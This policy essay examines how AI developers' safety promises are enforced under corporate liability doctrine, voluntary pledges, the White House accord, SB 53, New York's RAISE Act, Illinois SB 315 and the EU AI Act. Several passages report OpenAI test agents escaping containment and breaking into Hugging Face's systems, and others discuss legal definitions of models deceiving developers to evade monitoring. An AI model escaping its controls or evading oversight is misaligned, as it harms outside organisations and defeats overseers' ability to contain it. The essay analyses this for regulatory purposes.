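Many large companies avoid conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors file charges but suspend them while the company pays a penalty, cooperates and carries out reforms. If it does what it promised, they drop the charges. Diamantis explains the appeal of these agreements with the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm with about 75,000 employees that went out of business after its conviction. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, but only after the firm had collapsed.

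The threat to revive the charges is supposed to make the company keep its promises. In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement by failing to establish an adequate compliance programme. In 2025 the department settled for another agreement instead of a conviction.

These agreements also depend heavily on evidence the company collects. An internal investigation can cost $10 million to $30 million, more than most prosecutors' offices can afford. The company therefore pays for it, and may blame someone junior. Boeing identified a former chief test pilot as the person who had misled the regulator, and a jury acquitted him. Coffee wants prosecutors to join the company's audit committee in choosing an independent law firm to investigate, and to refuse a deferral unless the company reports itself or its investigation implicates a senior official.

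### Penalties on executives

Under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors do not have to prove that an executive knew about a violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a Baltimore warehouse, although he had delegated sanitation to others. He was liable because he had the authority to prevent or correct the problem and failed to do so. He was fined only $250, but two executives of an egg producer later received three-month prison sentences over a 2010 salmonella outbreak.

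Critics of the doctrine object to convicting people who may not have been personally at fault. Courts have applied it mainly to food, drugs and other public health matters. SB 53 contains nothing similar.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, identifies the responsible person in advance. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the bank must give them a written statement of that person's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in the manager's area, a regulator can penalise the manager if it shows that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 regulators fined the former chief information officer of TSB £81,620 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

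Before OpenAI's July test began, a similar regime for AI would have named someone responsible for containing it. That person could have pointed to the monitoring tool and the staff on call, and the regulator would have had to show that a reasonable manager would have done more. Managers who expect that argument may spend their time documenting reasonable steps instead of improving safety. A personal fine also loses much of its effect if the company or an insurer reimburses it.

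Florida is trying to hold an executive liable without any special regime for doing so. On 1 June 2026 it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, nine of them against Altman as well as the company, including negligence and unfair or deceptive trade practices. It alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, and that OpenAI compressed months of testing into a week to launch before Google. Unlike the Park prosecution, the case against Altman rests largely on what he allegedly did himself.

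Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its trade practices law. A violation counts as wilful if the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the state does not have to prove intent. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations and imposed a $375 million penalty under a cap of $5,000 per violation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. At Florida's maximum, the penalty for that many violations would be $750 million. A frontier developer could probably absorb that, but it could be a serious loss for an individual.

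Florida must first establish that its courts have power over Altman, who lives in California. He has reserved the right to contest this, Tom's Hardware reports. OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July, arguing that one claim depended on a federal children's privacy law. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September, more than three months after Florida filed it, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

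Later that month Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Florida wrote in its motion that OpenAI and Altman have asked the government to "tie them to the mast", Stan reports. If the court granted an order that also bound Altman, he could face sanctions for contempt for disobeying it.

OpenAI has said that ChatGPT "is not responsible" for the university shooting and that the company wants to work with states on industry-wide policies (Hindustan Times, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*). In private lawsuits over the shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If Florida's state court accepted that argument, the state's two product liability claims would probably fail, but its trade practices claims could continue.

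### Directors and OpenAI's agreement with California

Directors can be liable for failing to supervise a company. A court in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, set the test in the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of serious legal risks, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak, because its board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety.

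This duty is a weak protection for the public. Shareholders usually bring these cases on the company's behalf and must show bad faith rather than poor judgement, and any damages normally go to the company. Directors who set up a safety committee and read its reports will often avoid liability, even if the committee's decisions are bad.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general requires more of its directors. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the conditions on which he did not object. The advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in this agreement and a parallel one with Delaware. It considers the most important one to be a rule that the new company's directors must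 make safety and security decisions based only on OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, without weighing shareholders' financial interests.

OpenAI must also keep a Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit's board, with authority to require safety measures and halt a model's release. Delaware requires at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The other nonprofit directors can sit on both boards, so many of the people supervising the company may also be running it. Route Fifty reports that OpenAI did not answer questions about how it would protect the nonprofit's independence. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still called the outcome a substantial improvement on the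 original plan.

California could go to court if OpenAI abolished the committee or stripped it of its powers. It would be harder to prove that directors had put profit ahead of safety, because the evidence would mostly be OpenAI's own minutes and messages. And if the committee honestly judged a dangerous test to be safe, OpenAI could allow the test without breaking the agreement.

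## Do developers keep safety promises that are weakly enforced?

OpenAI's agreement with California protects the public mainly if OpenAI's directors want to keep it. They may well want to, because companies often obey rules they could profitably break. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Winston Harrington, who proposed an explanation in 1988. The US Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it saw, and the expected penalty for a company it did pursue was small compared with the cost of complying, yet companies still complied a good part of the time. If AI developers behave the same way, even weakly enforced promises could reduce risk.

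### Why companies obey weak rules

Harrington's explanation depends on the company and the regulator meeting repeatedly. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) gives a numerical version. A regulator divides companies into a trusted group and a watched group. Each period, a trusted company has a 20% chance of being inspected, and a watched company has a 50% chance. The fine for a violation is 50 for a trusted company and 300 for a watched one, while complying costs 200 in either group. A trusted company caught in a violation joins the watched group. A watched company that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of becoming trusted again.

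The expected fine in the watched group is 150, which is too low to make a company comply if it considers only the current period. But complying also gives the company a 45% chance of returning to the trusted group, where a violator's expected fine is only 10. Suppose the company gives each period 90% as much weight as the one before. If it starts in the watched group, always violating costs it 1,500 in total, while complying when watched and violating when trusted costs about 880. The company therefore complies while it is in the watched group.

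This explains only partial compliance, because the company violates whenever the regulator trusts it. With these numbers, it would comply in about 31% of periods. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students play the company for money. Under these conditions, the students complied 11% of the time when the regulator trusted them and 63% of the time when it watched them. Harrington also assumed that companies were identical and that the regulator knew their costs. Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* that Harrington's result does not necessarily hold without those assumptions, and AI authorities don't know developers' costs.

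A regulator may also tolerate some violations to get more compliance elsewhere, as Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman argued the EPA might in *Regulatory dealing* (1999). An AI authority could similarly overlook a late report from a developer that agreed to repair its test environment. An observer who counted only fines would miss this kind of enforcement.

Some reasons to comply don't depend on the regulator's strategy. Cason and Gangadharan mention honesty, reputation and the hope of raising rivals' costs. A developer that already pays for strong safeguards gains if a stricter law forces its competitors to buy them too. Other companies behave well to avoid a stricter law, because a good record weakens the case for one.

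Reputation and professional norms probably matter at AI companies. Aalok Mehta, who used to work on responsible AI policy at Google, says in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that companies want people to trust their products, and that many of their employees worry about the risks. But a precaution only helps a company's reputation if outsiders can see it. Customers notice when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they can't tell whether its developer contained a test properly. Employees can often tell, though managers may overrule them.

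The paradox may also be weaker than it looks. Norwegian regulators inspect companies less than once a year and seldom fine violators, yet serious environmental violations seem relatively rare. Minor violations are common, however, and companies face a credible threat of harsh punishment for serious ones. Ordinary deterrence theory predicts this pattern. Low average fines therefore don't prove that companies would behave well without any threat of punishment.

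### Persuasion first, with punishment behind it

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite turned a similar idea into a strategy in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their regulator begins with persuasion. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator sends a warning, then seeks a fine, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. Once the company cooperates, the regulator becomes lenient again. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid with persuasion at the base, because most cases should end there.

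Regulators who start with persuasion do so because it is inexpensive and because many companies will fix a problem once someone explains it. Punishing a well-meaning company can make it resentful, so that it does only the minimum and hides its mistakes. But a cynical company can easily exploit a regulator that only persuades. A company's response to a mild request helps the regulator find out which kind of company it is dealing with.

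Mild enforcement steps work only if the developer believes that severe ones may follow. Suppose repairing a leaky test environment would cost a developer $20 million. The authority can send a warning, then impose a $1 million fine, and then suspend the developer's right to run such tests, which would cost the developer $500 million. If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance of a suspension, ignoring the warning has an expected cost of $51 million, so it makes the repair. If it thinks the chance is 2%, the expected cost is $11 million, so it ignores the warning and pays the fine.

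A more severe final sanction does not always help. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that a regulator whose only sanction is drastic is often too reluctant to use it. An authority would hesitate to shut down a model that hospitals and banks relied on, and the developer would know this. A series of intermediate penalties makes the threat of escalation more believable.

Companies must also believe that the authority can act. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) models a company that has gone some time without an audit and can't tell whether the inspector is unwilling or unable to audit it. If the company suspects that the inspector is unable, even a determined inspector may deter it very little. AI authorities are especially open to this suspicion because they are short of technical expertise.

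Gradual escalation also takes time. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within about two weeks of the first alert. A regulator that had started with a letter asking for cooperation might still have been waiting for a reply. For tests that could cause severe harm, an authority would need to be able to start with its more severe sanctions.

### Rules that make companies write plans

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the case for letting companies plan their own precautions and compare this approach with two older ones. A technology-based rule prescribes the method, such as running dangerous tests on machines with no internet connection. A performance-based rule prescribes the result, such as no model entering an outside system, and lets the developer choose the method. A management-based rule, like SB 53's, prescribes neither and relies on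 the developer's own plan.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules suit industries where companies differ widely and regulators struggle to measure results. Their examples come from food safety, industrial accidents and pollution. A food processor, for instance, has to find and control the points where contamination could enter its production line. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, since developers' methods differ and outsiders can rarely measure how safe a test is.

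The usual objection to letting companies write their own safety plans is that it invites outward compliance, because a company has a reason to promise cheap precautions instead of the ones that matter. Coglianese and Lazer accept that nobody can say precisely what good management is, which makes bad management hard to punish. The regulator therefore has to judge the plan, check that the company follows it, and find out whether it works, so it can end up with more work than if it had written detailed rules.

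Rules that require companies to plan can still change what they do. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared factories in American states that required pollution-prevention planning with factories in states that didn't. The factories that had to plan reported larger cuts in the toxic chemicals they released. They supplied these figures themselves, but regulators and neighbours at least knew what to look for. There is no comparable measure of the danger that a frontier developer creates.

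### How developers score

The most systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises comes from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies on eight commitments secured by the Biden administration, which most of the companies made in 2023. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model.

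Wang and colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. They searched for evidence in material the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored one for each indicator its documents showed it had met and zero for each of the others. The average total was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero in that area.

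These scores depend as much on what companies disclosed as on what they did. A company may score zero because it broke its promise, or because it kept the promise but published nothing about it. Secrecy is reasonable for some security measures, and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. The scores may also be too high, since the researchers relied on companies' own descriptions of what they had done. The study also can't show how much the pledges changed companies' behavior, because a company might have tested its models anyway. Its best-supported finding is that outsiders could not confirm almost half of what the companies had promised.

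Safety frameworks are more detailed, but many of their promises are hard to break. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 frameworks for the research organisation SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

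Low scores are partly to be expected from a young industry, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest for governance, where companies could borrow familiar arrangements such as internal audit. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero for involving internal auditors.

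SaferAI graded companies' written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than its framework promises. The wording also makes these promises harder to enforce. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and a developer that says only that it may consider a pause can carry on without breaking its word. It is often unclear who has the final say on these decisions. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

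### Promises loosened, missed and kept

Some developers have failed to keep even simple promises. In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months, but did not publish it until August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the safety report that normally accompanies a major model, and published one weeks later. Google said the release was experimental, but the public could already use the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking a pledge it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

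Other developers have changed their promises before having to keep them. OpenAI's revised April 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic alone to be bound while competitors raced ahead.

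Competition is a serious reason for a developer to suspend a safety promise, because the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes its place. But a promise that lapses when competitors behave badly gives little protection in a race, when it is most needed. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against one another's conduct could weaken their standards together. They also found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. Unless companies publish what they changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is sensible or a retreat from the commitment.

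Developers have also kept promises that were burdensome. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards against misuse for biological weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but its framework called for caution if it could not rule this out. The safeguards used extra computing power and risked blocking legitimate requests. About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer required protection against some insiders who might steal the model.

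In February 2026, the same week it loosened its framework, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It risked a contract worth up to $200 million, and the government told federal agencies to stop using its products. This shows that a developer will sometimes give up money and political favour for a principle. But the refusal concerned how a customer could use a model, so Anthropic did not have to slow its own research to keep its word.

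In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. By then OpenAI was under investigation and in the news almost daily over its escaped agents, so it may have acted more because of outside pressure than because of any earlier promise.

These cases are a biased sample because missed promises attract more attention than kept ones. Still, in both of the two largest retreats, keeping the promise could have put the developer behind its competitors. An auditor who checked only whether each company had followed its current framework would have found no breach in either case. A breach can at least lead to a penalty where a law makes the framework binding, as in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

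### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 asks its six signatories for four layers of control. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), these are technical controls on models, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems. Every signatory except SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had also made the 2023 commitments.

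Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, says in Sanger's *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026) that the people who drafted it knew voluntary pledges would not be enough. President Biden followed the pledge with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. Sanger points out that the new accord goes further in one respect, because the companies agreed to place outside experts inside their development process with the power to raise the alarm.

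The wording of Trump's AI safety pact is weak. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. The word "will" appears just once, where they promise to meet regularly to set standards. Martin used to help run the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, whose agreements with companies must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

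The record of self-regulation without sanctions is discouraging. After the 1984 Bhopal disaster, American chemical companies set up a programme called Responsible Care. *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that had not joined. Voluntary rules do let companies try different methods before a legislature fixes one in law. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it says the accord leaves questions open.

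On 3 December the White House added deadlines. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance by the same day.

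A signatory that does nothing by the deadlines in Trump's voluntary AI safety accord breaks its promise, but the accord states no consequences, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The other signatories could complain, and the company would probably get bad press, which might matter if it were trying to attract customers or prevent a stricter law.

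The main legal route is through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against deceptive business practices. Mehta explains that a company that breaks a public commitment may be deceiving the public. The FTC can more easily act on a promise to hire an auditor by a set date than on a stated belief about what companies should do. Even so, it would have to show that the broken promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. For a first offence, the FTC usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and the company faces large penalties only if it breaks that order. Facebook's $5 billion fine in 2019 was for breaking an order issued seven years earlier.

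The government has at least threatened to be stricter. In October the leaders of its AI task force, one of whom chairs the FTC, told companies that late reports and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. In Ayres and Braithwaite's terms, the government has given companies a warning without telling them the next step. It showed in June that it could force models off the market with export controls, but the accord does not make breaking a promise grounds for using that power.

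A signatory could also do very little without openly breaching its commitment. It could hire an auditor on 31 December and give it a narrow task. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The company could therefore meet the hiring deadline months before anyone had examined a model.

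## How far do the laws in force rely on the developer?

Parts of the White House accord have counterparts in law, where breaking a promise can lead to a penalty. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing those rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

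| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a detailed framework and follow it | Publish a framework, follow it and have a yearly audit (from 2028) | Document models; assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Who sets the standard? | Developer | Developer; the state can add reporting rules | Developer | The Act in outline, a code of practice in more detail, and the developer's own framework |
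| What must the developer report? | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The same, with incidents due within 72 hours | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours; audit results | Serious incidents; other information on request |
| Who supplies the evidence? | Mostly the developer; some employees and the public | Mostly the developer; the public | Developer, then also an auditor | Developer; outside evaluators if it gives them access |
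| Who carries out the safe act? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Who can impose a consequence? | Attorney General, through a court | Attorney General, through a court; a state office for failure to register | Attorney General | European Commission, subject to court review |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

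### What California can check

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a combination of trust and checking. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies are then supposed to verify what the companies claim.

The act relies more on trust in developers than on verification. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the state's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers file, and may review reports from the public. But the act gives the office no right to inspect developers' logs, question their staff or test their models. The Attorney General has general powers to investigate companies, but needs some reason to use them.

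The developer also has some control over what the state sees. It must send summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so if it assessed nothing in a given quarter, it may have nothing to send. It can remove material from its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years, which an investigator could ask for later.

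The public sees less than the state does. California's public records law doesn't cover the incident reports or the internal-use summaries, and the annual reports the state must publish from 2027 will combine incidents without naming companies. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed report could show attackers how to get past a safeguard. But a developer's customers may never learn that it reported an incident, which removes much of the pressure of bad publicity.

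Under SB 53, a developer can also change the standard it has to meet. It has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification, but no authority has to approve the change. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training more capable models, and nothing in the text of SB 53 prevented it from doing so.

### Why the Hugging Face break-in was probably not reportable

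The only incidents that California's SB 53 requires developers to report are "critical safety incidents". The Hugging Face break-in probably did not count as one, although legislators had such dangers in mind, since the act's findings mention both AI-enabled hacking and loss of control.

The act's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, including a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. But under the act, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines, but nothing suggests that its losses approached $1 billion.

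The definition also covers loss of control of a model, and theft of or tampering with its weights, but only if these cause death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, but there are no reports that they physically hurt anyone.

A developer must report one kind of incident even if it does no harm. In this kind, a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could try to argue that the July agents meet this part of the definition because they escaped from an environment that was supposed to hold them. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a software flaw is not deceiving the company. It could also point out that the definition excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit, although its test was designed to elicit hacking, which is not quite the same as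 deception.

For most losses of control, then, the duty to report begins only once somebody is hurt. New York copied these definitions, so its shorter deadline would not have helped. A legislature could fix this by requiring developers to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers, however small the damage.

SB 53 might still have applied to the July test in another way, because a large developer's framework has to cover internal use. If OpenAI promised containment or monitoring in its framework that the test lacked, it broke the law by not following the framework. But that depends on the framework's exact wording, and an earlier dispute had shown how hard such a question can be to settle.

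### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a safety framework

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for such models, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

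OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, a model needed these safeguards only if it combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It accepted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex. But it published that report with the model, so outsiders first saw the clarification when OpenAI was already relying on it.

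Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was using the supposed ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it earlier.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model did not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. An authority wanting to settle the question would have had to build a test that OpenAI did not have.

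Two provisions of the act help somewhat with the legal question. Its good-faith exception covers a developer's statements, but not its failure to follow its framework. If a court agreed with the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's honest belief in its own reading might protect its public statements about compliance, but would not excuse the missing safeguards. The act also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. Even so, a judge might be reluctant to fine a company for choosing the more lenient of two plausible readings.

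The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting one sentence before the release and publishing a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, similarly called the allegation embarrassing for OpenAI because SB 53 requires so little.

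Stricter enforcement of self-written rules would also discourage developers from making specific commitments. A developer that published a precise plan and once fell short of it could be in more legal trouble than one that had never promised anything precise. If a court had fined OpenAI for breaking a specific commitment, other developers' lawyers would have advised them to make fewer. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject, which leaves plenty of room for vague phrases such as "as appropriate".

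### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, which the New York State Senate published, follows SB 53 almost word for word in many places, but several of the changes make the state less dependent on the developer.

The framework must describe the developer's methods "in detail", and a court could use that requirement against a developer whose plan was too vague to follow. The 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, which could encourage it to delay concluding that one has occurred. Neither deadline does much about a developer that avoids searching its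 logs.

In New York, a developer needs approval from an office in the state's Department of Financial Services for any schedule for the internal-use summaries other than every three months, whereas California lets the developer choose. The same office can make rules to implement the act and can consider further reporting requirements, such as information after an incident, so New York may be able to ask for better evidence without a new law. The act has no comparable provision on setting minimum safety standards.

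The RAISE Act also has a requirement that resembles a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. But the statement covers details such as the company's addresses, main owners and contacts. The developer does not have to show that its models are safe, and the act gives the office no safety grounds for refusing. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, which is about half a second of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

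Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires more evidence than the California and New York laws do. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify its yearly independent audit as the main step beyond those laws. The disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties for large developers start in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Carahsoft's summary of the act, developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours.

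The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own safety framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor could have asked for the test results and any internal messages about what the framework meant. The auditor could then have told the public whether OpenAI had interpreted the framework the same way before anyone complained. But it would have had no basis for objecting to a weak framework that the developer had followed.

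The act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others. Some developer influence is ordinary in lawmaking, and the changes may have improved the bill. But no state will receive one of these audits before 2028, when the models of 2026 will be of little interest.

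In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for penalties when a developer breaches these safety duties. If the attorney general declines to sue, perhaps because the office has other priorities or cannot follow the technical argument, the breach goes unpenalized. California also lets certain employees sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger, but such a suit covers only the retaliation.

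### Counting operations

The state laws apply only to developers of very large models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The count includes later training, such as fine-tuning, and the operations used to train any earlier model that the new one builds on.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.05 × 10^26 operations, so it would be a frontier model. With 30 trillion tokens, it would take about 0.9 × 10^26 and would not be one. A developer could therefore keep a model outside the law's scope by using about a seventh less text, probably without making it much less capable.

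Legislators had sensible reasons for counting operations. A developer can estimate the total before training, whereas no one knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. The threshold also spares small companies. But if developers find ways to get more ability out of each operation, increasingly capable models will fall below a fixed threshold.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He also wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated the operations used to train Claude models. The developer therefore holds the main evidence on whether the law covers a model.

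SB 53 covers Anthropic as a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but most of the duties attach to particular models. Anthropic's framework has to apply to its "frontier models", and it has to report critical safety incidents that involve them. The act only encourages reporting for other models, so Anthropic would have no duty under SB 53 to report an incident caused by a Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic can include such models in its framework voluntarily, and a careful developer probably would.

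The act's whistleblower rules are broader. They protect certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks from any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model of any size. The act could therefore protect an employee who tells the Attorney General about a danger that the employer did not have to report.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It has to consider whether outsiders could verify which models the law covers. The department cannot change the threshold itself, so the old definition would still apply to developers until the legislature acted.

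The EU's rule is more flexible. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumed that a model posed systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models, based on criteria such as test results, the number of users and the tools a model can use. A developer that trains a dangerous model with fewer operations can therefore still face the stricter duties, but only if the Commission learns enough about the model to designate it.

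### What the European Commission can request

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explains how a company can comply, but each signatory still writes its own safety framework. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) notes that the Commission has promised signatories more trust and told other companies to expect more requests for information.

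If the Commission suspected that a developer's test environments were leaky, its first formal step would be to request information under Article 91 of the Act. It can ask for the documents that the law already requires and for anything else it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of its request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer must reply, and it is responsible for any misleading answers even if its lawyers reply on its behalf.

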